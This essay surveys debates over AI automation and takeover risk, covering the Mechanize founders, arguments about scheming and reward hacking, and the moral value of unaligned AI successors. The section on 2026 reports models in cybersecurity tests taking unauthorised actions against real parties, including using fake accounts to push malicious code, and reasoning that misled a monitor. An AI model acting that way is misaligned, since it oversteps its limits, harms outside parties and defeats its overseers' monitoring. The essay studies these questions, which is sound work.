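Tom Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks METR's result is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing stops AI from helping much, but a shortage could still limit progress later. If a laboratory's engineers spend half their week fixing bugs, a model that fixes bugs can double their output, but it can't double it again if a lack of chips is holding up all the experiments.

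Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo. He told Patel that he and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about the software-only singularity, and that the evidence didn't justify giving it more than a 20% chance of happening within three years.

Erdil's expectations for the near future seem to have moved more than his date for full automation. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game from Steam. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI finished such a game without any tutorials in its training data. If Erdil's new prediction for 2027 is right, AI will be able to do this about two years after he called it very far off.

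Slow, broad automation is still more likely by Erdil's estimate. But a one-in-five chance of something much faster is quite high for people whose company makes AI more capable, especially since Besiroglu had accepted that an early AGI would probably lead to a software-only singularity.

### Would automation happen anyway?

The founders argue that refusing to help build AGI because of its risks would change very little. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. They think economic incentives and the laws of physics largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order.

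The founders' best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. They also estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

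These examples are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. People would still have had telephones without Bell. But the examples don't show what happens when governments agree to restrict a technology, which is different from one company deciding not to develop it.

Barnett and his co-founders base this argument on past attempts to restrict technology. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. Nuclear power is an exception, but countries that give it up can burn coal or gas instead. Human cloning is another, but they argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think governments can't prevent a technology that brings quick and overwhelming gains, and they cite nuclear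 weapons as proof.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed example of restraint. Several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread, but only nine countries have them, and many others could build them and have decided not to. Restraint came too late to prevent the bomb, but it has limited the number of countries that have it, which is worth something.

The comparison also relies on the claim about growth. If two countries had equally large economies, and one grew at 30% a year and the other at 3%, the first would be about ten times as rich as the second after ten years. Few governments would accept falling that far behind. If automation added only a percentage point or two to annual growth, a country could refuse it much as some refuse nuclear power. Because the pressure comes from falling behind a rival, it would also be much weaker if the main AI powers had all agreed to wait and could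 check that the others were doing so.

Erdil had been less certain of the outcome six months earlier, when he allowed that effective global regulation was possible. In the essay, Barnett and colleagues also say that delaying the technology or regulating its use may be possible, though giving it up entirely is not.

That admission matters a good deal because the founders' case for starting Mechanize is about timing. They want to bring automation forward so that people can enjoy its benefits sooner. If Mechanize brings it forward by a month, people get the benefits a month earlier but have a month less to prepare for the dangers. If Mechanize doesn't change the date, it has neither effect. The founders therefore can't use inevitability to excuse the lost preparation time while taking credit for the earlier benefits. They need to show that sooner is better, and the last part of their essay argues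 this, mainly by appealing to medical cures and material abundance.

Critics also dispute that the order in which technologies arrive is fixed. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. This could matter even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose researchers will eventually produce both an AI system that can break into most computers and another that can find and repair their weaknesses. People would be much safer if the second came first, and funders and governments can influence the order by deciding what to pay for.

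Jan Kulveit objects that the founders treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Kulveit grants that humanity isn't very good at coordinating today, but thinks it is getting better, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could steer its own course. This is more a hope than a finding, and the founders could reasonably ask whether it will come true before AGI arrives. But their claim covers the entire future of civilisation, and a few centuries of failed bans are not much evidence for it.

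One can also agree with the founders that automation is coming and still dread it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a fellow technological determinist points out that governments that no longer need their citizens' work may have little reason to look after them. Citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness, or on whatever power they keep once their labour isn't needed.

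## Why do some former safety researchers think an AI takeover is unlikely?

The Mechanize founders want full automation soon partly because they don't expect the automated workers to take over. They are very familiar with the arguments for expecting a takeover, and Barnett was publishing detailed criticisms of those arguments two years before the company existed.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want.

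Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the most technical version of the optimists' case. Their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of a takeover at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023). Belrose and Pope clearly know the standard case for AI risk well, but their essays don't make them converts in the way that the Mechanize founders might be, because writing about alignment isn't the same as taking a safety funder's money.

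### Do language models already grasp human values?

For years, one of MIRI's main worries was that people wouldn't be able to tell a machine what they wanted. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone whose mother is trapped in a building asks a genie to get her further from the middle of it, and the genie throws her out. Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both requests left out things that mattered, and human values are so complicated that a programmer could never list everything that matters.

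In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made this problem much easier. OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gave its judgements openly, so developers could use them. A developer could describe an outcome to the model and ask how good it was, instead of trying to write down everything people value. For example, a model like GPT-4 can tell that carrying the mother downstairs is better than throwing her out.

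MIRI's usual answer is that a clever enough AI was always going to understand human values, and that the hard part is getting it to care about them. Barnett mostly accepts this, and says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values. But he argues that MIRI used to expect both understanding and caring to be hard, and should admit that understanding has turned out easier. He seems to be right about the history, since Soares's 2017 talk treats choosing the right objective and making a machine pursue it as separate tasks.

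Even the easier part isn't finished, because a model that rates outcomes well when asked about them may do badly when another AI searches for outcomes it will rate highly. In an example from Belrose and Pope, a hospital's AI generates many plans for operations, and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the winner might be one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope conclude that heavy optimisation gives silly results rather than cunning ones. But a silly plan can still kill the patient, and such plans result from searching hard for a high score from an imperfect scoring program.

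Barnett went further in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He thought it more likely that good behaviour carries over to new situations, as many other things models learn do, than that GPT-4 was only pretending to be ethical. He granted that this didn't settle how smarter AI would behave. One reason he gave for hope was that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

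Checking work is often easier than doing it. A person who couldn't design a bridge may be able to check that a design meets the building code. This isn't true when somebody is hiding something, because a programmer can slip a back door into a large program much more easily than a reviewer can find it. Whether people can supervise a smarter AI therefore depends partly on whether it is trying to fool them, which is what the supervision is meant to find out.

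### Does training give developers what they ask for?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. If AI training is similar, a developer can reward helpfulness and get something else.

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails because evolution can change only genes. A genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and it contains nothing that a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. It is therefore more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. People who grow up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

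This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution, but the analogy with upbringing also gives some reason to worry, because parents can reward only what they see. A child whose parents punish every lie they catch may learn to be honest or to lie better. A model that learns to cheat the grader in an RL environment is like the child who learns to lie better. The founders accept that such cheating, known as reward hacking, is a real problem, but they don't think it suggests that AI will cause human extinction.

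Belrose and Pope add that AI systems are "white boxes", because developers can read and alter any part of a model, which nobody can do to a child or an employee. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a model's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. This reply applies more to inspecting models than to training them, because gradient descent can improve a model without anyone understanding how. But if two models behave equally well and only one has the goals its behaviour suggests, developers need to understand the numbers to tell which one it is.

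Byrnes also worries that even if there were an easy way to control AI, competition might lead some developers not to use it, a problem that better training wouldn't remove.

The founders also dispute the evidence that AI systems have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and flatter, that Hitler was human, and that most chatbots rarely behave in these ways. They add that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans.

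It isn't very reassuring that these behaviours look human. People can restrain one another because no individual is much stronger than everyone else combined. Those who have come closest to escaping that restraint, such as absolute rulers, have often behaved terribly, even though their motives were ordinary human ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most important claim is that people will get only one try at controlling AI that is strong enough to take over. Developers can test their methods on weaker AI first, but they couldn't recover if those methods then failed on the stronger kind. The founders answer that there is no sharp line between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that is strong enough. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but it can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend some time in that middle range, where people can notice faults and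 fix them. Companies made cars and planes safer in this way, and OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

A gradual rise in AI capabilities would certainly help, but only if the systems' faults are visible. Unlike a plane with a bad wing, an AI system that understood its situation might hide its faults during testing and reveal them only once it was in use. Each round of fixes would then remove only the faults it had failed to hide.

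### Does counting possible goals prove anything?

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith gives a counting argument for expecting it. A sincerely helpful model must have fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have nearly any goal, because behaving well in training is a useful step towards nearly all of them. There are therefore many more possible schemers than sincere helpers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

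In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) test the same reasoning on a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A program that gets all 992 examples right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, and only one such program adds every pair correctly. The network did well on pairs outside its training examples, although counting implies that it should have learned the examples and failed on nearly all other pairs.

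Neural networks can represent the bad programs. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Such networks exist in enormous numbers, yet ordinary training avoids them.

Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Without a good reason to divide the possibilities one way rather than another, the assumption can be used to prove anything. For example, it can give any event a 50% chance, because the event either happens or doesn't.

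Critics of the essay, including Byrnes and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that it should have counted settings of the network, and that more settings produce simple programs than complex ones. In a network with 100 on-off switches, for example, if real addition requires 20 switches to be in particular positions, the other 80 can be in any position, so 2^80 settings can add. If memorising the examples requires 90 particular positions, only 2^10 settings do that. Addition is then 2^70 times as common, so counting settings correctly favours addition over memorisation.

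This better way of counting is less encouraging when applied to scheming. Testing a network on new sums shows whether it has learned to add, but a competent schemer passes its tests. Almost any long-term goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, and there's no obvious reason why helpfulness should be the simplest of these goals.

The critics and defenders also discussed an experiment, published in 2023, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. This supports Belrose and Pope, because it suggests that training doesn't need to cover every possibility. But the researchers knew which mistake to look for, and the agent was far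 too simple to deceive them about its goal.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much too confident. Refuting Carlsmith's argument would remove a reason to expect scheming, but it wouldn't show that scheming is that unlikely. Belrose and Pope also give some direct arguments against scheming, such as that it requires chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard for a network that works like a collection of shallow networks. But developers have since taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so this argument is now much weaker.

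Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a "true" goal behind its behaviour. They compare such a system to a frog that catches flies. Asking whether the frog is after flies or little black dots may be pointless, because in a pond it would do the same thing either way. But the difference matters if someone rolls lead pellets past the frog, because a frog that is after black dots would eat them. People worried about takeover can stop talking about inner goals and still ask what an AI system will do in a situation unlike any in its training.

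### Would AI systems trade with people or rob them?

Even AI systems with goals of their own might leave people alone if they would lose more by taking over than by dealing with people. Barnett and Erdil lean towards a view of AI in which this could be true. In their podcast for Epoch AI, they moved from discussing a single AGI to considering many separate AI systems influenced by economic forces.

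The argument for trade starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Suppose people and AI systems together have wealth of 100, a fight would destroy 20 of it, and the AI side would have a 70% chance of winning the rest. The AI side could expect 56 from fighting (70% of 80), and people could expect 24. Both sides would do better by agreeing on a split that gives the AI side anything between 56 and 76.

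Law makes such agreements easier to keep. AI systems would need contracts and property rights to deal with one another, and any system that helped to rob people might reasonably worry that it could be robbed next. So they might respect people's property even if they didn't care about people at all.

However, the terms of the deal depend on who would be likely to win a fight. If the AI side had a 99% chance of winning and a fight would destroy only 1% of the economy, it could expect to get about 98% by fighting, so people could keep at most 2%. That would still be as much as people have today if the economy grew to 50 times its current size. But AI systems that were still getting stronger could demand a new deal the following year, and nobody would be able to hold them to the old one.

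Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer that others can't take by force. A robber can steal a baker's bread today, but to get bread tomorrow he needs the baker alive and reasonably willing to bake. A field, by contrast, is as useful to a thief as to its owner. People generally don't negotiate with wild animals before building on their land, because the animals have nothing to sell and can't put up much of a fight.

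This is awkward for the Mechanize founders, who expect automation to make people rich. In the economy they predict, people would live on their capital because their labour would no longer be worth much, which would remove one of the main reasons not to rob them.

That doesn't make robbery inevitable. Retired people in rich countries own a great deal and produce little, and the law still protects them. They vote, they have working children, and the police expect to retire one day too. AI systems would have none of these reasons to protect human owners unless developers managed to give them some, so the argument from trade still depends on alignment at least partly succeeding.

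### How did AI models behave in 2026?

When Erdil debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, they disagreed about how AI systems far more numerous and capable than people would treat them. They also disagreed, according to Patel, about how much it matters that current models are mostly nice, although there was evidence by then that models weren't always.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

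Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they were willing to do harm to finish the task, and that their reasoning was biased. Claude Mythos 5, which behaved worst, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs, it mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

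In his 2023 post, Barnett said he didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or similar tasks. Mythos 5 came uncomfortably close to such a failure when it pursued a narrow task by means that nobody wanted. But unlike the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which floods the room because it doesn't know any better, Mythos 5 could describe the harm it might do. Barnett was therefore right that models would understand what people value, though this understanding might not be enough, as MIRI had argued.

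In the same assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other AI systems or tried to avoid oversight. This supports the optimists, because 10 to 34 hours on the open internet would have given the models a good opportunity to act on any hidden plans. The models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that told them to attack a computer, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

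Still, people who expect a takeover argue that money, access and freedom from interference are useful for almost any task, so an AI system could seek them without wanting power for its own sake. Mythos 5, for example, looked for money and accounts because it needed them to complete a test.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar experience with models it had deliberately connected to the internet. It reported that in 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 attempts. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

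Anthropic then tested newer models, and the results bear on the founders' claim that developers can fix problems as they go. In a reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a big improvement within one year, but 30% is still very bad.

However, the reconstruction really was a simulation, and the newer models did harm only after writing that it was one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models do better. The models may be better trained, or they may be able to tell when someone is testing them. If the cause is better training, the founders have a good example of their method working. If the models are noticing the tests, developers are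 partly measuring how well a model recognises a test, and the improvement could disappear outside testing.

Finding the faults was also harder than the founders' comparison with cars and planes suggests. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first search, through about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated.

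Results were better when UK AISI gave four Claude models opportunities to quietly sabotage AI safety research. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*.

Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and once led alignment work at OpenAI, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

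### What would count against each side?

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's method resembles theology more than science, because no observation could prove it wrong. They compare being suspicious of a friendly AI to being suspicious of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, they say, but nobody should believe they are without specific evidence of a plot.

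People trust a colleague who brings them cookies because they have a lot of experience with colleagues, but they have very little experience with AI systems cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies kept training their models until they sounded friendly, so that friendliness, like cookies from a salesman, is weak evidence of what lies behind it.

The founders have a point, though. If an AI system would behave well until it could take over, its good behaviour before then is not evidence that it won't. Anyone who believes an AI would act this way should name an earlier sign that would appear if they were right, and accept that its absence counts against them.

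The founders' theory has a similar weakness. They treat blackmail, flattery and Nazism in AI systems as evidence that the systems have human motives rather than alien ones. But people have done almost every kind of bad thing, so it's hard to imagine any misbehaviour that couldn't count as human.

Both sides could be more specific about what evidence would count against their view. The low-risk view would be much less plausible if models outside tests began to pursue the same unassigned goal from one task to the next, hid such a goal from their developers, or helped copies of themselves avoid correction. It would also be weakened if faults that developers thought they had fixed kept coming back in more capable models.

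The high-risk view would be less plausible if much more capable models still accepted correction when they had a real chance to resist and no reason to suspect a test. It would be even less plausible if researchers could read a model's internal workings well enough to check its motives and found no hidden ones.

People could get the best evidence from AI systems that are strong enough to have a real opportunity to resist but weak enough for people to stop. Barnett and colleagues expect a period when AI is at this level, with time to find and fix its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever people learn during that period will still have to work the first time on a stronger system.

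## Would a future run by AIs with other values be a catastrophe?

An AI's obedience to people does not determine whether the future it made would be good. An obedient AI could keep a dictator in power for a thousand years, and a disobedient one could conceivably found a civilisation of happy minds. *Safe AI and moral AI* treats safe behaviour and moral behaviour as separate goals for developers, and argues that avoiding large-scale harm should come first when they conflict.

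How bad an AI takeover would be depends partly on what the AIs did afterwards. If they made something wonderful, most of the future's value might survive, however terrible the takeover was for the people who lived through it. Barnett uses this idea to argue against slowing AI down. Most other writers who have explored it do not draw that conclusion.

### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

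The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the issue in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by failing at alignment, though he was very unsure and could imagine revising the figure to 0% or to more than 90%. He evidently didn't expect a typical unaligned AI to be a good successor. But an average of 25% is compatible with a few being excellent and most being worthless, and he wanted people to work out which AIs would be good successors.

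People who look forward to AI descendants often compare them to children, but Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them to companies. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy to maximise its profits, and saw no obvious reason to be glad about it. He also distinguished caring about an AI's welfare from approving of whatever it chooses to do. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler, as many people would be. He worried that developers would make AI systems seem so human that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

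Still, he thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and supported this with a thought experiment. In it, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's, and none would have to run a 10% risk of extinction.

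A selfish civilisation could accept a new world without giving one up. The simulators would therefore first check whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, and hand over control only if they would. Christiano admitted that the argument was crazy and that this was a hopeless way to build AI. Still, the argument makes it harder to insist that only human descendants could deserve the future, because the simulated people would have evolved much as humans did.

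None of this led Christiano to favour acceleration. He saw building a good but unaligned successor as a fallback. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably good, he thought they should strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let them keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

### Barnett's case against assuming that human control is better

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) argues that aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, and that people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. A typical American household put 3.1% of its 2019 spending into gifts and charity. Most people go on eating meat, although many say they dislike the suffering it causes. Barnett expects companies to sell AIs that are obedient rather than highly moral, because few customers want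 to pay for a worker that puts the whole world's interests ahead of theirs.

Alignment could go badly for the AI systems. If being able to suffer made them more productive or cheaper to train, people might create enormous numbers of suffering workers, much as they now run factory farms. So Barnett thinks alignment might do more harm than good even if it works perfectly.

One hopeful reply is that selfish desires have limits. A person can enjoy only so many houses, so people who became rich enough might spend the rest of their money on morally better things. Barnett answers that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't clearly give away a larger share of their income. That is a fair point, but no one has yet been as rich as this argument imagines, and there is little evidence on either side.

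Barnett compares this human future with an AI one in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He first judges them by total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, no matter who has it. A total utilitarian doesn't mind whether AI systems share human preferences, as long as they have good lives.

Barnett gives several reasons to think AIs might be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that it isn't a rare accident. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. Barnett also argues that even a silly goal can bring real satisfaction. He sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch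 and an AI's desire for a paperclip, if both feel pleased when they get what they want.

He doubts that unaligned AI would be very alien, because developers train it largely on human writing. He thinks it might even be more utilitarian than people are. Many people want to leave wild nature alone, for example, while an AI without that preference might cover the land with data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment is "plausibly approximately neutral". In the comments below the post, he put the chance that alignment work does harm by that standard at more than 30% and perhaps more than 40%.

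He still supports useful alignment work, because it would clearly benefit people who are alive now. He opposes slowing AI down mainly because a delay would be bad for those same people. If human control and AI control are equally good in the long run, a total utilitarian has one less reason to delay AI, but no new reason to accelerate it.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett asks whether losing control would be so bad if nobody got hurt. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks but they keep their rights and grow richer. He compares the peaceful kind to what happened to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, who stopped running the country, though many of them invested in industry and did very well.

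The comparison is only partly comforting, since English aristocrats did much better than Russian ones. Aristocrats could also join the new ruling class by investing and marrying well. Barnett suggests that people might do something similar by uploading their minds onto computers, though nobody knows how to do this.

He argues that it is morally wrong to deny a mind its freedom just because it is made of silicon. He imagines scientists engineering children to serve their parents, giving them no independent rights and rewriting the preferences of any who came to want something else. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks much alignment research proposes the same thing for AI.

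Several philosophers share part of this worry. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against building AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators.

Barnett's comparison is most persuasive for AI systems that already exist and have moral status. It is less helpful for deciding which systems people should create, and that choice determines who runs the future. Parents who have no right to reprogram a grown daughter still don't owe existence to any particular kind of child. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that once people create AI that merits moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating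 the AI. That could be a good reason not to create such AI yet. Barnett recommends granting freedoms cautiously and gradually, because people know much less about AI systems than about children.

### Could property rights keep the peace?

If people are to lose power peacefully, AI systems need a reason to leave them and their property alone. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law instead leaves people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, so that the two sides could make a long series of small, profitable deals. They propose this to make people safer, and it doesn't require anyone to build AI sooner.

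Barnett took up their proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argued that an AI with legal rights could pursue its goals openly, so it would have less reason to pretend to be aligned. He would also keep some controls on AI systems.

Guive Assadi makes a different argument for the same reform. He was chief of staff at Mechanize when Filan (2026) interviewed him in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, but in *The case for AI property rights* Assadi tries to show that people could be safe even when their labour is worthless.

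Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that people would no longer feel their property was safe, so they would stop working and investing. If AI systems owned property under the same laws as people, robbing people would put the AIs' own property at risk.

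Property rights protect people least when people own a lot and AI systems own little, which is how things would start. Suppose people own 10% of the world's wealth and ten equally rich AI systems own 9% each. If the systems take everything people have and divide it equally, each ends up with 10%. The robbery is a bad bet for a system if it creates more than a 10% chance that the system will be robbed next and lose everything. If people instead own half of the wealth and the systems own 5% each, the robbery doubles each system's wealth, so it is a good bet unless the chance of being robbed next is above 50%.

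AI systems might also find it hard to catch up. A reader of Barnett's post on autonomy pointed out that developers could make huge numbers of copies of an AI system, and competition among the copies would push wages down to the cost of running them. The AIs would then own very little, even if they had the right to own property.

AI systems could also agree to rob only humans. Assadi replies that there are many other ways to divide the world into sides, and that most divisions don't lead to war. He thinks AI systems would be more likely to unite against people if people treated them as slaves.

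The history Assadi discusses is mixed on whether taking others' property benefits the takers. Andrew Jackson's government took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them, and Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. But white Americans went on trusting their own property titles. The distinction between people whose property was protected and people whose property wasn't remained stable enough for their economy to grow. Assadi accepts that the British colonists' destruction of the Tasmanians is the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. He concludes that AI systems are most likely to rob people if a very powerful AI society encounters human society suddenly.

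The chance of a sudden explosion in AI progress depends partly on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI that improves AI would speed up its own progress, and if r is below 1, progress would fizzle out. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent years. But chips and data were also growing in those years, and they would hardly grow during a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of one at 5% to 10%. Erdil later put it at 20%.

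Assadi's job was to help a company accelerate AI, but his argument for property rights depends on a gradual transition, not on reaching AGI soon. It requires that people have time to bring AI systems into the existing economy before those systems are strong enough to do without it.

Property rights also wouldn't stop crimes that an AI could hide. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argued that under well-chosen laws, most unaligned AI systems would do better by trading with people than by harming them. An AI of about human ability that turned to crime would risk being caught and switched off. A critic replied that an AI could secretly start a pandemic, which wouldn't infect AI systems. Suppose an AI has 100 in savings and would have 200 if its incompetent human business partners died. Even with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything, it would have an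 expected 120 if it released the disease. Barnett's argument therefore depends on police who can catch most crimes and keep up as AI systems get cleverer.

### Replacing people on purpose

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes a more radical proposal: once people can make artificial beings with much better lives, they should engineer human extinction so that those beings can have the Earth's resources.

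Shiller starts from the view, which many people accept, that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by warming the climate, even if our choice affects who gets born. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when this takes only a small sacrifice. Human lives are far from ideal, since people grow old, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. If artificial beings could avoid all this, the same land and energy would do more good supporting them than supporting human children.

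Shiller's proposal rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller wouldn't stop anybody from having children, and leaves open whether humanity would be wrong to refuse.

Shiller's argument depends on two large assumptions: that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. Designers would need extraordinary control over what they were making to create such successors, whereas an unaligned AI is one whose makers tried to give it certain goals and failed. The argument is therefore a better reason to become good at alignment than to build AI quickly, and Shiller doesn't call for acceleration.

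In a 2025 essay, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson argued that human-level AI might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He thought that the AI models of the time were more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and that developers could avoid rewarding the cruelty that evolution had often rewarded in humans.

Davidson also noted that a takeover would be evidence about the character of whoever carried it out. An AI that seized the world would probably be one whose training had gone badly wrong, but a person who did so would probably be worse than average too, since kind and modest people rarely try. Davidson regarded both outcomes as disasters to prevent and wasn't arguing for acceleration. The essay is a useful warning that human control doesn't guarantee a good future.

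### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the classic argument against expecting good things from unaligned AI. He argues that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one could ruin the future. A powerful mind that cared about happiness, beauty and discovery but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Another might have every human value except a concern for consciousness, and build a busy universe with no conscious beings in it.

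Barnett answers that AI picks up human concepts from human writing. A language model certainly has the concept of boredom, but it may not mind repeating the same experience for a billion years.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used numbers to illustrate the worry about values in the discussion of Barnett's 2024 post. In his example, there are a million possible sets of values, and people hold 1,000 of them in equal strength, including Shah's. If people stay in control, Shah's values get a thousandth of the influence over the future. Their expected share falls to a millionth if an unaligned AI gets its values at random from the whole million. Human control is then 1,000 times better for Shah and for anyone else whose values are among the 1,000.

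Barnett replied that, by the same reasoning, people should dread their grandchildren, because human values also change between generations. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah agreed that this was a bit worrying, but expected to have much more in common with future people than with AI.

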